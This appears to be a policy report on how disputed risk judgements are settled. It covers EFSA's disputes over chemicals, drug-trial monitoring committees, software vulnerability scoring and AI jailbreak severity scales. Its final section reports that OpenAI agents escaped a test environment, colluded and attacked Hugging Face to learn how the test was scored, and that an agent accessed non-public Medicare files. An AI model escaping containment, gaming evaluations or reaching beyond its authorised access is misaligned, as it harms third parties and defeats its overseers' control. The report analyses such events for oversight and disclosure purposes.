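Article 30 of the regulation requires EFSA to look out for conflicts between its scientific opinions and those of other bodies that do similar work. When it spots one, it must contact the other body, make sure that both have all the relevant information, and identify the points in dispute. If the disagreement is substantial and the other body belongs to the EU or a member state, the two must work together. They must either resolve the disagreement or publish a joint document that sets out what they dispute and where the data are uncertain, but neither has to change its opinion and no third party decides which is right.

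EFSA used this procedure for bisphenol A, a chemical in some plastics and can linings. In 2023 it cut the daily intake it considered safe from 4,000 to 0.2 nanograms per kilogram of body weight. Germany's risk assessment institute, the BfR, calculated a limit of 200 nanograms, 1,000 times EFSA's. The European Medicines Agency also objected to EFSA's method. Both doubted that the effect EFSA had relied on, a change in the immune cells of mice, showed harm to people. They and EFSA published joint documents explaining their differences, so politicians could see that the argument was mainly about how to interpret the mouse studies. In December 2024 the Commission banned the chemical from most materials that touch food.

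A similar document about Fable 5 could have been useful because Anthropic and the Commerce Department would have had to state whether they disagreed about what Amazon's technique did, what other models could do, or how much risk was acceptable. Anthropic could still have refused to withdraw the model, and the department could have restricted it.

There is little hard evidence that the European system produces better decisions. A 2018 Commission review of EU food law found that EFSA had strengthened the scientific basis of policy, but the Commission was reviewing its own system. EFSA's formal independence from politicians did not guarantee independence from industry. In 2012 the EU's auditors concluded that EFSA and three other agencies did not adequately manage their experts' conflicts of interest.

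### Glyphosate

The dispute over the weedkiller glyphosate shows why two competent bodies can reach seemingly contradictory verdicts. In toxicology, a hazard is something that can cause harm under some circumstances, while risk also depends on how much of it people are exposed to. A chemical that causes tumours in rats at enormous doses is a hazard, but traces of it on bread may pose almost no risk.

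| Body | What it asked | What it concluded |
|---|---|---|
| International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), March 2015 | Can glyphosate cause cancer at all? | It probably can |
| EFSA, November 2015 | Is glyphosate a cancer hazard, and how much can people safely consume? | It is unlikely to be a cancer hazard; 0.5 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day is safe |
| A joint panel of the UN's food agency and the World Health Organization (WHO), May 2016 | Do residues in food pose a cancer risk? | They are unlikely to |

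IARC is also part of the WHO, so the WHO had in effect said both that glyphosate probably causes cancer and that people are unlikely to get cancer from eating it. Both statements can be true because IARC's categories rank how strong the evidence is that something causes cancer, not how dangerous it is in practice. That is why red meat is in the same category as glyphosate.

But the distinction between hazard and risk explains only part of the dispute with EFSA, because EFSA also assessed the hazard and reached a different conclusion. IARC used published studies, including studies of commercial weedkillers, which contain other ingredients. EFSA assessed glyphosate by itself and also used unpublished studies from the manufacturers. The two agencies also interpreted some of the same mouse experiments differently. IARC counted a rise in tumours with increasing doses as evidence that glyphosate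 can cause cancer. EFSA's reviewers discounted the rise because it appeared at very high doses, other statistical tests did not confirm it, and untreated mice in earlier experiments had similar numbers of tumours.

Article 30 could not oblige IARC, which is not an EU or national body, to write a joint document with EFSA, and a planned meeting between the two did not take place. EU governments had to decide for themselves which experts to follow. In November 2017 they approved glyphosate for five more years, with 18 of the 28 countries in favour. In 2023 there was no required majority for or against renewal, so the Commission renewed the approval for ten years on its own.

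The process also had a weakness that EFSA's independence did not fix. EFSA had started from a draft assessment by the BfR, and a report commissioned by members of the European Parliament in 2019 found that about half the text in the draft's chapters on published health studies came from the manufacturers' application without acknowledgement. The BfR replied that regulators commonly adopt passages from an application after checking them. Perhaps it did check them, but a reader could not tell the BfR's judgement from the manufacturers'.

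A reform that took effect in 2021 addressed some of this. Companies must now notify EFSA of the studies they commission for an application before the studies begin, and EFSA publishes the studies when it receives the application. A company that leaves out an unfavourable study therefore has to explain what happened to it. Such a rule would have made it harder for Chubu Electric to hide its unused earthquake data. AI developers could register their planned safety tests in the same way. Because they run so many informal tests, the rule would probably have to apply only to tests they cite in support of a release.

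AI findings also raise questions of both hazard and risk. A researcher who gets a model to write working attack code has shown a hazard, but the severity of the finding depends on the risk. The US government stressed what Fable 5 could do, and Anthropic stressed how little the bypass added, so they were partly answering different questions.

### Committees that see a trial's results first

A drug company designs and pays for most of the trials used to decide whether it can sell its product. In most large trials, neither patients nor their doctors know who is receiving the drug. This prevents bias, but it also means the people running the trial may not notice if the drug is killing patients.

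In a drug trial, a data monitoring committee reviews the interim results separately from the company testing the drug. It usually consists of a few doctors and at least one statistician from outside the company, who meet at intervals to compare the results in the trial's two groups. The company may attend an open session about matters such as recruitment, but leaves before the committee discusses the comparison. The committee can recommend that the trial continue, change or stop, and the company decides. Guidance issued by the US Food and Drug Administration in 2006 advises companies to keep their own staff away from the interim comparisons and advises against members with serious conflicts of interest. Yet the company, or a steering committee that oversees the trial, generally chooses the members, and the company pays them. US law requires such a committee only for a small class of emergency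 research.

Testing a trial's results repeatedly raises the chance of a false alarm. If a drug has no effect, one test at the usual 5% level has a 5% chance of finding a difference by luck, and five tests as the data accumulate have about a 14% chance of finding at least one. Trial planners therefore often set stricter limits in advance. Under one common rule for five tests, a difference at the first test counts only if luck would produce one that large no more than about five times in a million, and the limit rises to about 4% by the last test. The committee treats these limits as guidance and will usually stop a trial on weaker evidence of harm than of benefit.

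The best-known success of a monitoring committee came in 1989. Doctors were widely prescribing two drugs, encainide and flecainide, to suppress irregular heartbeats after a heart attack, believing this would save lives. The US government paid for a trial, and the trial's monitoring committee recommended stopping both drugs early. Of 730 patients who had taken them, 56 had died, compared with 22 of 725 who had taken a placebo. Without the committee, more patients in the trial would have died, and doctors outside it would have learned of the danger later. Nobody seems to have randomly assigned trials to run with or without a committee, so the case for having one rests on examples like this and on the reasoning behind such committees.

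### Vioxx

The painkiller Vioxx shows the design both failing and working. When the FDA approved it in May 1999, its manufacturer, Merck, was already running a trial of about 8,000 patients to test whether it caused fewer stomach problems than naproxen, an older painkiller. In November 1999 the monitoring committee learned that 79 patients on Vioxx had died or developed serious heart problems, compared with 41 on naproxen. It let the trial continue and asked for a separate analysis of the heart data. It had a defensible reason, since the trial had no placebo group and naproxen might have been protecting hearts. But the committee's independence was doubtful. Harlan Krumholz and colleagues reported in the *BMJ* in 2007 that its chair had family holdings in Merck shares and received a consulting contract from Merck around the end of the trial.

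By the end of the trial, 20 patients on Vioxx had suffered heart attacks, compared with 4 on naproxen. Merck argued that naproxen protected against heart attacks. The FDA had no power to order a new label, so it negotiated with Merck, and the label did not warn of the heart findings until April 2002. In September 2004 the monitoring board of a different Merck trial recommended stopping that trial early, and Merck withdrew the drug within days. Unlike the first trial, this one had a placebo group. In the published results, 46 patients on Vioxx had suffered heart attacks, strokes or similar events, compared with 26 on placebo.

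That November, David Graham, a scientist in the FDA's Office of Drug Safety, told a Senate committee that the FDA could not protect the country from another Vioxx. He estimated that it had caused 88,000 to 139,000 heart attacks and strokes in the United States. His study of patients' records had found a higher risk at high doses, and he said his superiors had pressed him to soften its conclusions.

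Graham blamed the FDA's structure. The Office of New Drugs approved medicines and also decided what to do if they later turned out to be dangerous, while his own office could only advise. He testified that the division that had approved a drug tended to regard it as "its own child". To take the drug off the market, the division's staff would have to admit that they might have made a mistake, which was also the FAA's problem with the 737 MAX.

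Other FDA officials disputed Graham's account of the pressure and his estimate, which depended on assumptions about how many people took high doses and for how long. But in a 2002 survey by the health department's inspector general, 18% of FDA reviewers said they had felt pressure to approve a drug despite reservations. Approving offices also often have to reconsider their decisions. Nicholas Downing and colleagues found in *JAMA* in 2017 that 71 of the 222 new medicines the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010 were later withdrawn, given a prominent new warning or made the subject of a public safety notice.

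Some senators proposed an independent centre for judging medicines after approval. The Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government, disagreed in its 2006 report *The Future of Drug Safety*. It thought that the people who monitor a drug should learn from those who studied it before approval. It recommended putting safety staff on the teams that review new drugs and giving the safety and review offices joint authority over safety decisions after approval. It also asked Congress to give the FDA more money and stronger powers, and its commissioner a fixed six-year term.

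Congress passed many of the legal changes in 2007. The FDA can now require a company to change a label for safety reasons, carry out further studies or restrict how doctors prescribe a drug. The law also made companies publish more trial results and told the FDA to build a system that uses patients' records to detect drug safety problems. In 2009 the FDA's two offices signed an agreement that gave the safety office an equal voice on important safety issues. The commissioner did not get a fixed term, and the approving office still takes part in judging its own decisions.

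An early test of the new arrangement came in 2010, when the FDA's reviewers disagreed about whether the diabetes drug Avandia caused heart attacks. Graham was among those who wanted it off the market. The FDA published the competing analyses and put them to an outside panel of 33 experts, of whom 12 voted for withdrawal and 10 for tight restrictions. That September the FDA severely restricted the drug, and the European regulator suspended it the same day.

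Three years later the FDA lifted most of the restrictions, after researchers at Duke University re-examined a large trial and found no clear increase in heart attacks. The safety reviewers may have been too pessimistic about Avandia, just as the approving office had been too optimistic about Vioxx. Hearing both sides did not prevent a mistake, but the FDA had published each side's reasons, which made it easier to see which evidence needed rechecking.

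## How do software security researchers and vendors settle how severe a flaw is?

Software security has the longest experience with outsiders finding dangerous flaws in a company's product before anyone is hurt. Vendors, the companies that make the software, publish their own severity ratings, and customs that took decades to develop let researchers and others publish different ones. No court or regulator routinely rules on how severe a software flaw is.

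### From private report to publication

Under coordinated disclosure, a finder tells the vendor about a flaw privately and gives it time to fix the flaw before telling the public. Suppose a researcher discovers that she can read other people's messages in a chat program. She sends the vendor the steps to reproduce the problem. The vendor follows them, decides whether the result counts as a security flaw, rates its severity, writes a fix and sends it to users. Then both sides publish what they know.

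A vendor has little reason to hurry a fix while nobody else knows about the flaw, so finders set deadlines. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used products, generally gives vendors 90 days and then publishes the details even if there is no fix. In July 2025 it also began announcing, about a week after reporting each flaw, which vendor it had told and when the deadline would expire.

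If the vendor doesn't answer or disputes the report, or if the flaw affects many companies' products, the finder can turn to a coordinator. The best known is the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, founded in 1988. It passes the report to the affected vendors and helps them agree on timing, but it can't order them to fix anything. It normally discloses the flaw 45 days after the first report, whether or not there is a fix, and may do so sooner if attackers are already using the flaw. It invites vendors to comment, and its policy is to publish their comments even when they contradict its own assessment.

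The vendor therefore rates the flaw first, but knows that outside experts can soon check the rating. The auditors in the reformed Gujarat system were in a similar position, because an engineering college might repeat their readings.

AI companies could adopt parts of this easily. A company that runs a model on its own servers can fix it for every user at once, so it could often meet a shorter deadline than 45 days. Publishing a flaw is riskier, though, because a jailbreak for one company's model may also work on others, and nobody can repair the copies of an open model that people have already downloaded. In June 2026 there was no agreed deadline, and Amazon's finding reached a cabinet member two days after Fable 5 came out.

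### Disputed entries

The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme gives each publicly known flaw a number so that everyone knows they are discussing the same one. MITRE, a non-profit organisation, runs it with US government funding. Several hundred organisations can issue the numbers. Many are vendors that do so for their own products, so they can often decide whether a report about their own software gets an entry. If a vendor rejects a report, the finder can appeal to the organisation that supervises the vendor, and ultimately to MITRE or the US cybersecurity agency, CISA.

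Anyone who thinks an existing entry is wrong can use the same route. The programme can reject an entry that turns out to be a mistake. When the parties still disagree about whether something is a flaw, the programme can mark the entry "disputed" and point readers to the arguments, without deciding who is right.

Vendors can publish a severity score with the entry, and the National Vulnerability Database (NVD) has long added its own, so the same flaw may have two scores. The NVD belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Commerce Department agency that also houses CAISI.

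In August 2023 the catalogue listed an old bug in curl, a program that billions of devices use to transfer data. If a user set an extremely long wait between download attempts, curl might wait only a short time. The NVD scored the bug 9.8 out of 10. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the curl project, learned of the entry only after it was published and argued that the bug was not a security flaw. MITRE kept the entry but marked it as disputed, and the NVD cut the score to 3.3.

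In January 2024 the curl project became one of the organisations that issue CVE numbers, which gave it much more control over entries about its own code. Stenberg was probably right about the bug, but a less scrupulous vendor could use the same power to keep real flaws out of the catalogue. Bad ratings by outsiders also make it easier for AI companies to argue that they should rate their own models.

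### Do trained people agree on a score?

The usual scale is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). In version 3.1, a rater answers eight questions about a flaw, such as whether an attacker can use it over a network and how much data it exposes. A formula turns the answers into a score from 0 to 10. Scores from 4.0 to 6.9 count as medium, 7.0 to 8.9 as high and anything above that as critical.

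Suppose a flaw lets an attacker plant code in a web page, and the code runs in the browser of anyone who opens the page. Raters might agree that the attack is easy and does limited damage but disagree about two of the questions. Does opening the page count as an action by the victim? Does the harm spread beyond the component that has the flaw? With the other six answers held fixed, the formula gives:

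| | Harm stays within the component | Harm spreads beyond it |
|---|---|---|
| Victim has to act | 5.4 (medium) | 6.1 (medium) |
| Victim doesn't have to act | 6.5 (medium) | 7.2 (high) |

Under the official guidance, the victim has to act and the harm spreads, so the score should be 6.1. Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, asked people who use CVSS at work to score a flaw of this type. Only 58% gave the official answer on whether the victim has to act, and about 40% gave it on whether the harm spreads. If the two answers were independent, about 23% of raters would have got both right, and about 17% would have chosen the combination that makes this example "high".

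The study's 196 participants had used CVSS for six and a half years on average, and each scored four of eight flaws. They agreed very poorly on whether the harm spreads for all five flaws that the researchers examined. Years of experience made no measurable difference. People who consulted the official guidance while scoring did better, but about 30% of participants had never read it.

Nine months later, 59 of the participants scored two of the same flaws again, and 68% gave at least one a different severity. Of the 118 repeated ratings, 51 changed, 27 upwards and 24 downwards. If each rating had the same 43% chance of changing, independently of the others, about 68% of participants would change at least one of their two ratings. The result therefore looks more like noise across raters than carelessness by a few.

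The researchers picked questions that experts had called contentious, so people probably agree more about a typical flaw. But people also disagree outside the hard cases. Wunder and colleagues cite an earlier study by Holm and Afridi, in which 384 people used an older version of CVSS to score mostly randomly chosen flaws. The severity differed from the NVD's in 38% of their evaluations. CVSS 4.0, released in late 2023, replaced the question about spread with separate ratings for damage to other systems, and it distinguishes a victim who only opens a page from one who does something more. These changes should help with the two questions in the table.

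Nobody in the study had a financial stake in the score. An independent assessor would remove the conflicts of interest that biased the Gujarat auditors, but probably not this kind of noise. Noise also makes bias harder to prove. If honest raters call the same flaw anything from medium to high, a vendor that always chooses "medium" looks reasonable in each case, and the bias would show only in a long record of its ratings.

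Participants also struggled with missing precautions, which make an attack easier but do no damage by themselves. Under the official rules, a problem that can't cause damage should score zero. Some participants agreed, but others thought a zero would understate the problem. One had already decided that the severity was low and admitted to choosing an arbitrary answer to get a low score.

Anthropic and the government could have had a similar argument about Fable 5. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique got past a safeguard without reaching anything dangerous, much like a missing precaution that leads to no damage. An assessor would need to have a rule for such cases in advance.

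Even a consistent severity score isn't enough to decide what to fix first. The organisation that maintains CVSS warns that it measures severity and not risk, yet 59% of Wunder's participants used it to set priorities. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) reports that CISA has stopped basing its repair deadlines for federal agencies on CVSS and now uses a decision tree whose criteria include whether attackers are exploiting the flaw. Another system, EPSS, estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw within 30 days, which is possible because security firms record attacks across many networks. For a jailbreak of a hosted model, much of the equivalent evidence is in the model owner's logs.

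### Anthropic's scale for jailbreaks

Anthropic published a draft scale called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) in July 2026. Quartz (2026) names Amazon, Microsoft and Google among Anthropic's partners on the scale, so the company that found the Fable 5 bypass and the company that disputed its severity are designing the scale together.

An assessor scores a jailbreak on four axes:

| Axis | High score | Low score |
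|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The output is as good as an expert's, or greatly speeds up experts' work | The attacker could do as much with existing tools |
| Breadth | The technique works for many targets and kinds of attack | It works on a single software flaw |
| Ease of weaponization | The model does most of the work | The user needs skill, time and many attempts |
| Discoverability | The technique is public or very easy to find | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret |

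The sum of the scores gives a level from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the assessor stops there and rates the jailbreak CJS-0, however broad or easy to use it is.

The assessor may raise the resulting level but not lower it. Anthropic's examples of reasons to raise it are a model revealing an unknown critical flaw in widely used software, a jailbreak with no fix in sight, and a jailbreak that becomes much worse when combined with other unresolved findings. This rule is a sensible protection against late pressure, because an executive who dislikes a "high" rating can't change it to "medium", but the executive could still press the assessor to lower one of the four scores that produced the rating.

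The score for capability gain matters most. Anthropic says that weaker models could do what Fable 5 did in Amazon's tests. If that is right, the gain was zero and the finding would start at CJS-0. The draft scale turns the argument Anthropic used in June to defend its own model into a general rule. The rule is reasonable, but someone has to choose which other tools to compare the model with, and Anthropic made that choice itself in June.

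The result also depends on when the assessor makes the comparison. In Anthropic's Log4Shell example, the level falls to zero because defenders have better tools than they had in 2021. The baseline can also move because attackers get better tools. Suppose five companies release models within a few months, and each model can be jailbroken into writing the same new kind of ransomware. Each company can point to the other four, so all five jailbreaks score zero, although attackers can now do something they couldn't do a year earlier. The scale would be useful for deciding whether to withdraw one of the models, but it wouldn't show that all five companies need better safeguards. An assessor could catch that by also comparing each model with the tools available on a fixed earlier date.

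Discoverability has a similar but smaller weakness. A company that makes its finders sign secrecy agreements can claim a lower score because trusted reporters are keeping the technique confidential. Secrecy reduces the danger for a while, but someone else may find the technique independently, and the company might not notice.

### Who applies the scale?

Anthropic's draft doesn't assign the scoring to an outside body or give anyone a right of appeal. Outside researchers can submit possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 through HackerOne, a company that runs programmes for reporting security flaws, and Anthropic reviews them. If Anthropic scores a jailbreak CJS-1 and its finder thinks it should be CJS-3, she can argue with Anthropic or publish her objections. The government can also disagree, as it did in June, but it has no formal way to contest a score other than imposing its own remedy.

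In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) support the scale but not this arrangement. They say AI companies boast about how well their models withstand testing, so admitting to a serious jailbreak is embarrassing. They propose that an independent expert hear appeals. A company could override the expert only if its leaders approved, and it would have to count the override in published statistics. The company would keep the final decision, but outsiders would notice if it repeatedly overrode the expert. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for several of these companies. He says that even with his group, they dispute severity and set the timetable for fixes alone.

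Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* describes the scale as part of a bid by Anthropic to write the rules for the whole industry, though it agrees with Anthropic that the June bypass was minor at most. Resilient Cyber warns that a scale owned by the companies under evaluation will lack credibility. It also says the four axes leave out context, since the same jailbreak is far more dangerous in a model that can operate a company's systems than in a customer service chatbot.

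Vendors have also always had a say in software security scales, and some publish ratings on their own scales. Others can keep them in check by rescoring a flaw and publishing the result, as the NVD did with curl, even if it does so badly. An AI company's involvement in designing a scale would matter less if outsiders had enough access to apply the scale themselves.

### Competing scales

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Anthropic, Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI, released a Jailbreak Rating Framework. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, it is strikingly similar to Anthropic's draft, though nobody has confirmed that Anthropic contributed. It also covers cyberattacks. Its four components, two for severity and two for likelihood, correspond closely to Anthropic's axes, but each is scored from zero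 to three.

The Forum defines some of the scores quite precisely. A jailbreak gets a three for scope if it works, without a redesign, for at least two unrelated kinds of attack, such as finding flaws and writing malware. It gets a three for capability gain if the jailbroken model performs about as well as it would with no safeguards. The baseline for capability gain includes what criminals can already buy. Black-market services sell attacks that flood a website with traffic, so help with such an attack would score zero unless the model did it better. The Forum says that companies should still use their ordinary policies to deal with a jailbreak that scores zero.

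The Forum invited comments until 21 December and advised against relying on version 1.0 in the meantime. It could use that time to test whether raters agree on the scores. Developers, outside researchers and government testers could each rate the same 20 jailbreaks without knowing whose model was involved. Lower average ratings from developers would suggest bias. If ratings varied as much within each group as between groups, the definitions would need more work.

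OWASP, a software security non-profit, has a broader scheme called AIVSS, which covers many kinds of AI flaw and had reached version 0.8 by mid-2026. Resilient Cyber argues that OWASP would be a better home for a jailbreak scale because people from many kinds of organisation take part. Its author isn't neutral either, as he is a founding member of AIVSS, alongside people from the National Security Agency, CISA, Google and Anthropic.

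A scale from 0DIN, which pays for reports of jailbreaks, measures something quite different. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* gives this formula:

score = 10 × (0.25 × share of vendors affected + 0.15 × share of models affected + 0.30 × share of subjects it works for + 0.30 × fidelity)

Fidelity measures the quality of the model's output. A jailbreak that affects 3 of 5 vendors and 7 of 10 models, works for 2 of 3 subjects and has a fidelity of 80% scores 6.95. The formula has no term for what an attacker could do without the model. With the same fidelity, a jailbreak that worked for every vendor, model and subject would score 9.4, even if it revealed only information already available in library books. The same jailbreak would be CJS-0 on Anthropic's scale.

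This makes sense for 0DIN, which uses the scale to sort hundreds of submissions a month and wants to know how badly a technique defeats safeguards in general. But a government deciding whether to suspend a model needs to know how much harm the technique would cause. If one side in a dispute quotes the 9.4 and the other quotes the CJS-0, they may still agree on all the facts.

### Where outsiders can report AI flaws

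A fair severity scale is of little use if researchers have nowhere to report the flaws they find. Longpre and colleagues (2025), in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, proposed adapting coordinated disclosure to AI. They asked for a standard form for reporting flaws, company programmes that accept many kinds of flaw and protect good-faith researchers from legal action, and a shared system for sending each report to every company the flaw might affect.

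By August 2026 companies had adopted only some of this. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found concrete ways to report jailbreaks only at OpenAI and Anthropic. Both run bounty programmes for jailbreaks that help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A researcher has to be accepted, sign a secrecy agreement and send her work to a company that grades it by criteria she can't see. Under Anthropic's agreement, participants need the company's consent to discuss even jailbreaks it has already fixed. It is unclear whether a participant may warn a second company whose model has the same weakness.

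Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 is much more open. Anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing a secrecy agreement, publish it after coordinating the timing with Anthropic, and tell other affected companies, though the programme doesn't pay for submissions. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that Anthropic opened it because of the pressure after the suspension, not because cyberattacks are worse than biological weapons. If so, the other programmes could be opened in the same way.

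Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. Google argues that such problems need long-term work across several disciplines, and directs people to the feedback buttons in its products. These buttons let users complain about an answer but not explain the method that produced it. SpaceXAI gives an email address for safety problems. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper wrote to that address about a jailbreak that elicited step-by-step help with a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

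Companies may have a legal reason to ignore the most alarming reports. If a company acknowledges a report, a victim's lawyer can use the record to show that it knew of the danger. However, ignoring a report it has clearly received could look even worse in court.

Finders face legal risks. Testing a model for harmful output generally breaks its owner's terms of use, and companies' promises not to pursue security researchers may not cover jailbreaks. Since 2022 the US Justice Department has told prosecutors not to bring charges under the main computer crime law for good-faith security research, but a company can still sue a researcher or close her account. In 2024 researchers asked for AI safety testing to be exempted from the copyright law that bans breaking digital locks, but the US Copyright Office recommended against it.

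Employees who report a danger have different protections, under whistleblower law. For outsiders, the simplest protection would be a written promise from the company not to sue or ban anyone who tests its model in good faith, keeps harmful output private and gives the company time to respond. The company would still have to define good faith, since someone seeking help with an attack could also claim to be doing research.

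Barton-Cooper and Gleave would eventually give much of this work to a clearinghouse modelled on CERT/CC. It would take reports all year, grade them on a common scale, tell every affected company and the relevant government bodies at the same time, and let the finder publish once the companies had had reasonable time to fix the problem. The clearinghouse would give a verdict on severity, which goes further than CVE's practice of marking an entry as disputed, but it would have no power over the remedy.

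Under the proposal, participating companies would pay for the bounties. A central pool also paid the auditors in Gujarat, but the researchers there stopped factories from choosing their auditors as well. A clearinghouse would need similar protection, such as fixed contributions that a company couldn't withdraw after a bad grade.

In July 2026, researchers from MIT, Stanford, Princeton and other universities released a first piece of this, a free tool called FLARE-AI that sends reports of AI flaws into CERT/CC's existing process. AI companies don't have to respond to the reports. Members of the Frontier Model Forum have had an agreement since March 2025 to share information about threats and vulnerabilities. The agreement helps them learn about jailbreaks found at other member companies, but it doesn't give outsiders who find a flaw an independent assessor.

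## How far are AI developers judged by anyone but themselves?

When an outsider reports a jailbreak, at least two parties know about it. But AI companies also make judgements that nobody else may hear about, such as whether a new model is safe enough to release, or whether something an agent did during a test was serious. (An agent is an AI model that carries out tasks by itself, for instance by running programs.) The largest companies have written rules for these judgements, and in autumn 2026 two of them began letting outsiders in to check.

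### Who decides under the companies' own rules

Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026. Under the policy, the company's specialists write a Risk Report on its models every three to six months, and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead with development or release. Afterwards they inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic.

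The board and the Trust have to approve a Risk Report themselves if its case for going ahead relies heavily on marginal risk, the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger other companies' models already pose. This exception is sensible because every company in a race can make that argument. Anthropic made a version of it in June to defend Fable 5, though the rule covers Risk Reports, not disputes about a single jailbreak.

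Anthropic must obtain an outside review only when a report covers a model that could roughly double the speed of AI progress and the public version leaves out so much that readers can't judge the conclusions. The company itself decides whether a model could speed up progress that much. When it ruled out a related threshold for Claude Opus 4.6 in February, Anthropic (2026) admitted that this required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Since April, the Trust has also been able to demand a review, and it must approve the reviewers.

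Reviewers must not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and they may criticise its conduct in public as long as they don't reveal confidential information. But they can receive the report up to a week after the board does, and they have 30 days to comment, so they may give their verdict more than a month after the chief executive has decided. Anthropic says it will try to move the review earlier.

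OpenAI has a similar chain. Under its April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff reviews the safeguards for a dangerous model. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that the group can recommend releasing the model, testing it further or strengthening its safeguards. The company's leadership accepts or rejects the advice, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision. The Verge's Jay Peters reported in 2024 that this committee could delay a launch over safety concerns. In May 2026, OpenAI still called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026).

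The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also leave approval to the company's own governance bodies. None of the three companies gives an outsider a veto. Anthropic's Trust comes closest to having one, but it usually learns of the decision after the chief executive has made it.

A company can also reorganise the people who judge its models, which it could not do to an outside assessor. OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks, in August 2026 and gave the work to other groups, according to an AI-generated summary in the OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026). The Safety Advisory Group is a separate body, and the new arrangement may work just as well.

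### OpenAI's record in 2026

The best evidence in favour of self-judgement is that OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after its own alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developers intend. The company gave up revenue to avoid a harm that would have fallen partly on other people, and the threshold arithmetic gives no reason to expect that of an owner.

However, OpenAI made this decision soon after its agents had attacked another company, when a second scandal could have been very damaging. Because OpenAI would have borne more of the harm itself, it was willing to withdraw a model at a lower level of risk. The decision may therefore be better evidence that outside pressure works than that the framework does. Outsiders also can't see which models passed OpenAI's tests but would have failed a stricter assessor's, so a company that holds back one model in ten looks careful even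 if it should have held back three.

In another case OpenAI was slow to tell the party affected. It learned in August that one of its agents had opened non-public files belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and told the government on 10 September, between 10 and 40 days later. It may have needed some of that time to work out what the agent had done, but it could have sent a short warning first. Warning a victim privately does not risk helping attackers, as publishing a software flaw early can.

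California has since sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, says 80 incidents showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. These are one side's allegations, but they suggest that the few incidents the public knows about in detail are a poor sample of how OpenAI judges itself.

### The Hugging Face investigation

The incident with the most outside scrutiny began in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. Some of its agents broke out of the test and attacked Hugging Face, the leading online repository for AI models. Hugging Face reported that an autonomous AI system had attacked it on 11 July. OpenAI announced on 21 July that its own models were responsible, according to *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* by Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien.

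Hugging Face, the victim, reported the attack before OpenAI did, although OpenAI had warnings. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes some of them. By OpenAI's account, a model first gained administrator access to one of the company's internal systems on 26 June, 15 days before the attack.

OpenAI then brought in outsiders. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the security firm CrowdStrike helped validate its key findings. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, and Redwood Research, another research organisation, studied how the agents had behaved. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms of METR's involvement in detail.

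Two people from METR and one from Redwood worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in total. The plan was for two days at the end of July, but OpenAI invited them back twice in August to fill gaps in their data. Mostly with the help of AI, they read about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning, and over 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers. They couldn't run the main model involved because OpenAI had closed off access to it. METR took no fee but used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's computing for free.

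OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, and it allowed at most thirty verbatim quotations from the agents' reasoning. METR says OpenAI removed nothing else that mattered to the conclusions, except where the report notes it.

The investigators also tested whether OpenAI had given them all the relevant records. At first they had only about 285, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the last visit they received 1,196, picked by a simpler and broader search. They sampled 100 of the agents' messages at random and checked whether they had the record of the agent that wrote each one. From this they estimated that they had a bit over 90% of the relevant activity. Other assessors could copy this check, but it is weaker here because OpenAI supplied both the messages and the records.

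METR and Redwood concluded that about 1,200 agents meant to work in isolation had found a way to communicate, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. The attack seems to have been an attempt to learn how the test was scored.

OpenAI's report and the outside one by METR and Redwood differ mainly in what they cover. OpenAI's is 37 pages long and the other is 91, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI explained why its safeguards had failed and what it would change. METR and Redwood added much of what the public knows about how the agents worked together, according to SC Media UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations*. *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, objects that OpenAI, unlike METR, quoted almost none of the models' reasoning.

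The two reports can't fully corroborate each other. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking its claims was not part of METR's job. The investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had asked for, whereas Boeing has no such say over the questions in an NTSB crash investigation. The seven questions did not cover whether the safeguards had worked, how far the intrusion had gone, whether OpenAI's repairs would be enough, or whether the attack belonged to a wider pattern. In effect, METR and Redwood helped to establish the finding, while OpenAI kept control of the remedy and of most of the evidence on severity.

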